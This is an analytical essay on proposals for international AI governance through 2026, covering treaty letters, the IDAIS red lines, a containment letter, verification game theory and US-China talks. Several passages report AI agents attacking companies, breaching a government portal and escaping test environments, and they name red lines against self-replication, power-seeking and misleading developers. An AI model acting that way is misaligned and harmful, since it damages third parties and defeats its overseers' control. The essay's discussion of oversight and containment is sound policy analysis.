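On 30 October 2023, just before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, a group of experts published an open letter calling for an international treaty. According to PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), the group included Bengio, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, the former AAAI president Bart Selman, and Luke Muehlhauser, a member of Anthropic's board. They wanted the summit to set up a working group to draft a blueprint for the treaty.

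*Urging an International AI Treaty* gives the four main parts of their proposal:

- limits on the computation used to train any one model, which would fall over time as training methods improved;
- a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics;
- access to safe models through APIs, which let people use a model over the internet without having a copy of it;
- a commission to monitor whether countries comply.

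Lowering the limits over time would account for better training methods, but it could eventually restrict small developers. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. If the limit never changed, then after three years companies could build a model that would once have needed eight times the permitted computation. To prevent this, the treaty's members would have to halve the limit every year, and after ten years it would be about a thousandth of its original level. By then it might well apply to universities and small companies, the kind of developers that OpenAI's leaders wanted to leave alone.

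The signers hoped that shared access to safe models would reduce the incentive to race. It probably would for a business that only wants to use AI, but not for a government that wants AI for its armed forces or doesn't want to depend on a foreign supplier. The treaty's four parts also include no penalty for a country that breaks it.

Bengio's comment on the letter was milder than its text. He wanted governments to agree to require companies to show that systems above some level of computation are safe. A company with good enough evidence could then train a larger model, which a fixed limit would forbid regardless of the evidence.

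The governments at the summit issued a joint declaration about AI's risks, but they did not start work on a treaty.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have included Chinese scientists from the beginning. The dialogues are unofficial, so participants cannot commit a government to anything, but one aim of the first meeting was to inform discussions between governments, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*.

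| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the joint statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that AI systems must not cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | An international body and checks on developers |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | Misalignment and international cooperation |
| London | 2026 | Loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI |

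The first statement, which accompanies CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, opens by calling coordinated global action "critical". The requests became much more specific in Beijing, where participants agreed on red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that an agreement would forbid outright. In their view, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it can do any of these things.

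IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would require developers to demonstrate that their systems won't cross its red lines, using thorough tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The participants also wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Bengio, Hinton and Yao, who were among the participants, made nearly the same request in *Science* two months later, so the two texts are not independent evidence that experts favour this level of spending.

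The July 2026 incident illustrates how hard it is to draw a precise red line. OpenAI's agents attacked several companies but apparently did little damage, so they may not have crossed a line that forbids causing serious harm. If the line instead forbids the ability to cause serious harm, other models may have crossed it without attacking anyone. A developer would then have to prove that its model lacks that ability, which is much harder than showing that the model has behaved well so far.

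In Venice the participants turned to enforcement, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports. Their system has three parts, described in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*:

1. Each developer shows its own country's authorities that its systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.
2. An international body coordinates the national authorities. Over time, it could also set standards for their work and verify that each country is enforcing the rules.
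3. Countries could put pressure on those that don't comply, for example by restricting access to their markets.

The international body would therefore mostly check governments, whereas OpenAI's proposed agency would inspect AI projects directly. The United States and China should find checks on governments easier to accept, because neither would have to show its companies' secrets to inspectors who might pass them to the other. But each would have to trust the other's national authority, or find a way to verify its work without access to much of the information it inspects.

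Restricting market access is a promising penalty because it doesn't require sending inspectors into a hostile country. A company that sells its models worldwide would lose a lot of money. The penalty would have far less effect on a military project with no customers or a company that sells only at home. The participants saw the body as a first step and wrote that states would eventually need to go further.

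Tsinghua University reported that they also called AI safety a "global public good". Economists use this term for things that benefit every country whether or not it has paid for them, such as the eradication of a disease. Each country is tempted to let the others pay, so together they tend to spend too little. That is a good argument for funding safety research jointly, but it doesn't by itself show that a new body should restrict companies.

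At the two later meetings, participants focused more on AI that escapes human control. In Shanghai they addressed misalignment, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth meeting's declaration on the potential loss of control over AI systems.

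Many of the same people took part in several meetings, so the five statements did not come from five separate groups of experts reaching the same conclusion. Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton signed the second and third, as *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows. The statements are better evidence that eminent Chinese and Western scientists could keep agreeing while relations between their governments were poor. In Beijing they compared their task to the scientific and governmental cooperation that helped avert nuclear war, according to Silicon UK. So far, the scientists have cooperated more readily than the governments.

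### Red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, a much larger group published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, timed for the start of the UN General Assembly. Its signers urged governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed at first, including Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Former heads of state and ministers signed too. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* adds that some signers worked, or had worked, at Baidu, Anthropic, xAI or Google DeepMind.

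The signers offered examples of red lines but did not insist on any of them. Some of the examples in *Global call for AI red lines* would restrict what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance, social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) and the use of AI in nuclear warfare. Others would restrict what an AI system does, even at its user's request, such as copying itself autonomously or helping to design biological weapons.

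Leaving the list open let people sign without agreeing on which uses to ban, but governments would have to settle that before they could reach any agreement. They would also accept some bans much more easily than others. A ban on AI systems copying themselves mainly restrains developers, who can test for this before release, while a ban on mass surveillance mainly restrains governments, and some of those whose agreement matters most already watch their citizens closely.

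The signers also wanted an independent organisation to implement the agreement. They gave governments about 15 months to do all this. The deadline was ambitious but not unreasonable, because they asked for a political agreement, which states can conclude faster than a treaty that parliaments have to ratify.

By early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had not reached an agreement of this kind. They effectively ruled out meeting the deadline on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the suggested red lines, when the November conference in Geneva gave its experts another two years to work on a text.

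Governments also seem to have different priorities from the signers. Organisers of one session at the summer's AI governance meetings collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The White House adviser who spoke for the United States emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty. Governments can rank safety second and still support red lines, but the ranking suggests that many did not see red lines as urgent.

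### Plans from the heads of AI companies

At a G7 meeting in June 2026, executives of leading AI companies proposed sharing some oversight of AI with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only with major changes that would make the standards enforceable and give governments and civil society a role in writing them. Otherwise, companies would largely be writing their own rules.

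Hassabis published a more detailed plan on 14 July. He wanted the United States to set up a body that would examine the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He patterned it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the financial industry pays for FINRA, which oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency.

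Companies would share new models with the body 30 days before launch (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). The body would develop benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Reviews would be voluntary at first, but passing one could later become a condition of selling a model.

Starting with volunteers is quick because Congress doesn't have to pass a law first. Federal supervision might also help rivals slow down together without breaking antitrust law, an obstacle Amodei raised in September. But a company can refuse to take part until the reviews become compulsory, and the most reckless company has the most reason to refuse.

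A review 30 days before launch also comes too late for some risks. Fortune reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved in the July incident was an unreleased research system, so a body that looked only at models about to launch could easily have missed it. Hassabis published his plan a week before OpenAI disclosed the incident. He could fix the timing by having the body examine models before companies use them internally, but the companies would then be giving outsiders access to their most secret work.

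Amodei preferred an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), the agency would have legal power from its first day to block a model's release. This would prevent companies from refusing to take part, but it needs an act of Congress and, in practice, Trump's signature. Altman again compared his preferred body to the IAEA, but this time described it as a US-led forum. In 2023 he and his colleagues had written only of an "international authority".

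All three men wanted rules for a small class of frontier models rather than a broad crackdown on AI. They disagreed mainly over whether the government should have the final decision.

None of the three plans gives China an obvious place. Amodei's agency would be American, and the other two bodies would be US-led. Hassabis had discussed his plan with the White House, European officials and rival companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). In *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), a newsletter published a week later, Kahn reported both growing support for the idea and surprise at Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An American body could keep such a model out of American products but could not stop Moonshot from training another.

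A US-led body could still be a reasonable place to start. The companies with the most capable models are mostly American, and testing those models would teach people how to run an international system. The body could also slow those companies down while they kept a comfortable lead. But China would have little reason to join later if its rivals had already written the rules. The scientists at the Venice dialogue avoided this problem by proposing rules that Chinese and Western experts had agreed on, but they had no power to enact them.

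Hassabis hoped to launch his body by the end of 2026. In July, the reported progress was limited to talks and growing support, with no budget, staff or list of members. The accord that his company and its rivals signed at the White House in September partly overlaps with his proposal because it provides for outside auditors. But each company gets its own auditor, and the accord gives nobody the power to coordinate a slowdown.

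### The 2026 containment letter

After the July incident, AI and security researchers began to discuss what to do about models that break out of their test environments. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the resulting letter came from talks between people in both fields. They published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) on 13 October, with three requests:

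1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models with hacking abilities should immediately adopt much stronger containment. At first they should keep these models disconnected from the internet by default, which is known as airgapping.
2. An international body should set standards for safer ways to give such models more access, and keep a record of containment failures. Governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity would be consulted about it.
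3. Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

Taken literally, the first request would require taking some of the most popular AI products offline until someone had worked out how to connect them safely. The signers didn't define "cyber-capable", and the best general-purpose models are now also good at hacking. The request also covers models in deployment, which customers normally reach over the internet. The signers may have mainly meant the agents' own access to the internet, since they wrote of balancing the actions a model may take against how well people can predict it. That would be much less drastic, though a research assistant that can't look anything up would lose a lot of its value.

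After the 1975 Asilomar conference, the US government had detailed containment guidelines ready within a year and a half. An international body would probably take longer, because governments would first have to create it.

Compulsory reporting is probably the most useful of the three requests. A company that admits to an escape looks worse than a rival that hides one, so voluntary reports will tend to come from the more honest companies. If everyone has to report, researchers can learn which precautions fail and how often. But the letter has no legal force, and the signers didn't say who would lead or fund the body, or how anyone would make companies report, as Infobae pointed out.

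A copy of the letter from the day of publication lists 420 signatories, while dpa-AFX reported 463 from 34 countries. The list was still growing, which probably explains the difference. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University in Beijing and security specialists such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh. Much of security research is about containing software, so the signers' expertise fits their request better than in most letters about superintelligence.

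Some news coverage made the letter sound stronger than it is. BetaKit called the proposed body a regulator, and the Reuters headline, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), described it as enforcing standards. The signers asked for a body that writes standards and keeps records, and they did not mention inspections or fines. Reuters also reported that they argued voluntary commitments by companies were not enough. They may well believe this, and requiring companies to report incidents implies it, but the letter doesn't mention voluntary commitments.

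Reuters included two sceptical views, neither clearly a reply to the letter. LeCun, who didn't sign, has argued that the recent incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. The signers partly agree, writing that people can see the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger containment could have prevented. LeCun's diagnosis is a good reason to support better containment, but not necessarily an international body.

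Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Her claim is doubtful for unreleased models, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The signers were worried about this stage, since several of the escapes happened during tests.

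Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was more receptive to the general idea. According to BetaKit, he had recently suggested an international "technology stability board" that would regulate how companies test, evaluate and release models, and would include a way to report incidents. This board would be considerably more powerful than the body the signers asked for, and would depend on the US government's cooperation, since most of the leading developers are American. Two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration stopped blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests.

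## The argument from expert concern to an international body

People who want an international body on AI often start from expert warnings, but several steps lie between the two. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts think advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. The damage could cross borders, so a country can't protect itself by regulating only its own developers.
3. No company or state will slow down enough alone, because its rivals would pull ahead.
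4. An agreement to slow down together needs someone to assess the danger, set rules and check compliance.
5. States therefore need an international body to do this work.

Letters and surveys can support only the first premise, and only in part. AI Impacts' surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. They don't show that these researchers are right. How much a country should give up to avoid a 10% chance of disaster is also partly a political question.

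Evidence that the harm crosses borders has to come from what AI systems do. In 2026 Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Rules that Australia set for its own developers could hardly have prevented such a breach.

Employees of AI companies have some direct evidence for the third premise, because they see the competitive pressure. But OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026, so the premise is believable only for slowdowns longer than a few weeks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

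The fourth premise depends on the history of treaties. AI researchers had fairly high trust in international organisations in 2019, but that doesn't show that such a body would work. The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the premises support. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles without an international inspectorate, because each could monitor the other with satellites and, later, its own inspectors.

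*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes five approaches to governing AI internationally. States can rely on the effects one country's rules have abroad, apply existing international law, adapt existing organisations, create new ones modelled on existing ones, or invent an entirely new kind. Only the last two produce a new body, and states have recently preferred to extend what they already have.

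### Why rivals race, and what verification changes

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down doesn't solve it if neither side can see whether the other is keeping its word.

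Now suppose that if one side races in secret, inspectors will catch it with probability *d*, early enough for the other side to start racing too. A cheat who is caught gets 1 instead of 4. If B slows, A can expect this from cheating:

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*

That is less than the 3 A gets by slowing whenever *d* is above one third, so inspectors don't need to catch every cheat. If they catch 80% of them, the expected payoffs are:

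| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| **A races** | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by slowing if B slows, but still does best by racing if B races. Verification lets both sides keep slowing down, but each must also expect the other to take part. Public commitments can help create that expectation.

The required detection rate rises with the gain from cheating. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 78% of cheats (10 − 9*d* < 3). A government that expects an intelligence explosion to turn a small lead into a decisive one will therefore want much stricter inspection than one that expects steady progress.

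The payoffs also depend on how dangerous AI is. Leaders who think the winner would lose control of its own superintelligence might value racing alone at less than 3. They would slow down without inspectors, as long as they expected their rival to do the same. Leaders who think the danger is slight might prefer everyone to race, because they would get new medicines sooner, and they would then have no reason to want an agreement. Expert disagreement about the size of the risk therefore affects the third premise as well as the first.

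### What kind of body?

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues classified the functions an international body could perform and matched them to existing organisations. The team included Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Two months later, Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions. The table shows four of the main models and the requests from letters, dialogues and companies that fit them best.

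| Model | Precedent | Main job | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Summarise the evidence for governments | Judging whether there is "broad scientific consensus", as the 2025 superintelligence statement requires |
| Standards regime | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Set rules for national authorities to enforce | The Venice dialogue's coordinating body; the 2026 containment letter's standards |
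| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Check sites and activities directly | OpenAI's 2023 proposal; the 2023 treaty letter's compliance commission |
| Joint laboratory | CERN | Do research together | The 2023 treaty letter's safety laboratory |

A scientific panel would require the least of governments. Maas and Villalobos write that its purpose is to create common knowledge among states, as organisers of several letters wanted to do among experts. An AI panel would have much less research to draw on than the IPCC, which had 234 authors from 66 countries and used 14,000 scientific papers for one recent assessment. It would also start with much less preparation, because governments had sponsored climate assessments for almost two decades before they created the IPCC.

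Ho and colleagues also worry about politics. Governments review key IPCC documents line by line, which makes the documents harder to dismiss later but gives each government a chance to object. The IPCC tries to inform policy without prescribing it. An AI panel might find this difficult if it had to decide whether scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because its answer could end a prohibition.

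In civil aviation, ICAO sets standards, national authorities apply them to airlines, and ICAO checks the countries. States can refuse flights from countries that fall short. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could similarly restrict imports of AI from countries that an international organisation hasn't certified. The scientists at Venice proposed much the same a year later. The main problem is speed, because negotiators can take years to agree on a standard, while the best AI model may be out of date within a year. An AI organisation would also have to decide which systems to cover, since billions of people already use AI.

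Ho and colleagues describe a scale of oversight. At the mild end, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the middle, an organisation checks whether national regulators are doing their jobs. At the strict end, inspectors visit data centres. Stricter checks give better evidence, but fewer governments are likely to accept them. The pause letter's request to track large pools of computing power would fit somewhere between the middle and the strict end, depending on who did the tracking.

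A joint laboratory would give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. But companies own those models and might not share them. The laboratory could also hire safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be more useful. CERN had less trouble of this kind because companies weren't competing to build better particle accelerators.

Signers of the 2023 treaty letter wanted people everywhere to have access to safe models. Providing that access requires another kind of body, which Ho and colleagues compare to Gavi, the alliance that helps poorer countries get vaccines. Governments might accept inspections in return for access, but sharing general-purpose models could also spread their dangerous abilities.

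The treaty letter combined three jobs. The IAEA combines two, promoting peaceful nuclear technology and inspecting nuclear sites. Combining jobs makes membership more attractive, although an organisation that promotes AI may be reluctant to publicise its dangers.

### A detailed design for a prohibition

The 2025 superintelligence statement called for a prohibition without explaining how anyone would enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* fills in much of the detail. Aaron Scher and his three co-authors propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. It would limit the total number of calculations that developers use to train a model:

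| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict, at a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report their training runs. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took an estimated four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

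The coalition would check compliance by watching the specialised chips that AI needs. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers, and officials would track new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored site. Inspectors at these sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

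If 16 unmonitored chips each perform 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, together they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they would reach the level that requires approval in roughly a week and the prohibited level in about two years. A small secret project could therefore easily avoid the approval process, but would have trouble breaking the ban itself.

Better training methods would gradually undermine this. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two thirds every year. After two years, the same 16 chips could train a model in less than three months that used to take them two years. They therefore also want to restrict research on better methods, although they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think such restrictions are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the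 necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and possibly stronger action to disrupt their projects. The coalition might lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years successfully solving misalignment problems, which could take decades. The four researchers concede that the world would lose useful AI in the meantime, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this, so they suggest starting with transparency measures.

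Their design is mostly meant to stop developers from training dangerous models. They warned that if developers had already trained a model that could automate much of AI research, governments would also need to control how people ran it, which would require more invasive checks. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research its models already do suggest that such a model may be close. If so, limits on training alone are already a weaker safeguard than when the four proposed them.

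### Objections and replies

Expert disagreement weakens the case for some international bodies much more than for others. A government that doesn't know whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50% has a good reason to fund a scientific panel, because learning more would help it decide. It has a much weaker reason to ban research for decades. Scher and his co-authors reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since other industries take strict precautions against far smaller risks. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on their view of what to do about a risk, and they can't claim that most AI researchers share that view, since only about a third of AI Impacts' latest respondents preferred slower AI progress.

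Many people also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement. Ho and colleagues note that negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. AI is in some ways easier to monitor, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while someone can grow dangerous bacteria in a small laboratory. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what a company is doing with a finished model, so limits on training are easier to verify than limits on automated AI research.

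Even good inspectors can't stop a country from openly leaving an agreement. Scher and his co-authors admit that a country with plenty of chips could then move towards superintelligence before others had time to stop it. Destroying the chips would give others more time, but people would lose the AI they use now.

Distrust is especially strong between the United States and China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said at a panel discussion that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. A Chinese state newspaper described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back. The US government made this suspicion more plausible by tightening restrictions on advanced chips on 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

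An international body could also entrench the countries and companies that already lead in AI. Under the MIRI design, two countries would initially control changes to the rules. Demis Hassabis's proposal for a US-led standards body raises a similar concern, and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* found it unclear why rivals such as China would follow an American body's standards.

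Ho and colleagues think a small group may have to deal with urgent risks first, because a large membership slows decisions. But they warn that such a group can find it harder to recruit other countries later. Scher and his co-authors respond to the worry about power by arguing that, without an agreement, as few as one to ten people could control superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to someone who expects a company to build superintelligence fairly soon and keep control of it.

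Finally, national rules are usually quicker. They can also affect other countries, because companies often prefer to sell one version of a product everywhere. US export controls already limit which chips foreign developers can buy. After world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre (2026) called in *Statement* for licences, liability, a halt to self-improving AI and the exclusion of unsafe companies from markets. He wanted every country to enforce these measures immediately and did not ask for a new international body.

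National rules don't remove the pressure to race, since a country that halts development alone can still fall behind, but they may have to come before international ones. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need to make their own companies report serious incidents before they could warn each other about them.

### What governments have set up

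By early December 2026, governments had created forums, a scientific panel and a new organisation, but no international inspectorate for AI.

At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These meetings help governments agree on a general direction, but none created a body that could check what companies do. Governments sometimes struggled to agree even on a statement, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the one in Paris in 2025.

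The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the IPCC, the panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. Aguirre writes that on 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" the next day, but President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

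China has gone furthest in creating a new organisation. In July 2025, it proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference where Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). A year later, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). At least five more, including Brunei and Vietnam, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

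WAICO's main functions are to align technical standards, help AI systems work together and support open-source development, according to RCC, a regional communications organisation. It is also meant to widen access to AI. It combines a standards regime with some of the benefits of Ho and colleagues' access body, but its functions don't include inspecting developers, so people who signed a letter because they feared superintelligence would get little of what they asked for, at least at first.

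Experts' calls seem to have had little direct role in founding these bodies. Neither the Bletchley declaration nor the UN resolution cites an open letter, and the resolution builds on the Global Digital Compact, which states adopted in 2024. Xi Jinping presented WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, and Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Experts may still have had some indirect influence, since officials could have read the letters without citing them.

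### Talks between the United States and China

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to begin a broader dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after that agreement, and the pacing statement also came later, so neither event can explain it.

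The pacing statement gave a slogan to people who wanted the talks to go further. On 10 September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which recommended that the two governments find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. During trade talks later that month, the governments held their first dialogue on AI, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

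At their summit in Washington at the end of September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The resulting "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore about AI in general, and its name doesn't mean the governments are discussing the ban proposed in the 2025 superintelligence statement.

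US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of biological and cyber weapons (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). These topics overlap with the experts' concerns more than WAICO's functions do. But the experts VOA interviewed expected at most a system for reporting incidents, and McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on.

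An incident channel fits none of the four models in the table. Maas and Villalobos include emergency response as a separate model. It is probably the easiest for rivals to accept because each can warn the other without slowing down or admitting inspectors. An incident channel could keep a runaway agent's attack from being mistaken for a deliberate one, but it would do little to prevent the attack.

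Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account of the talks, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether the separate round of AI talks planned for November took place.

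China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He can accept a hotline without changing that position, but not inspectors with the power to enter American data centres.
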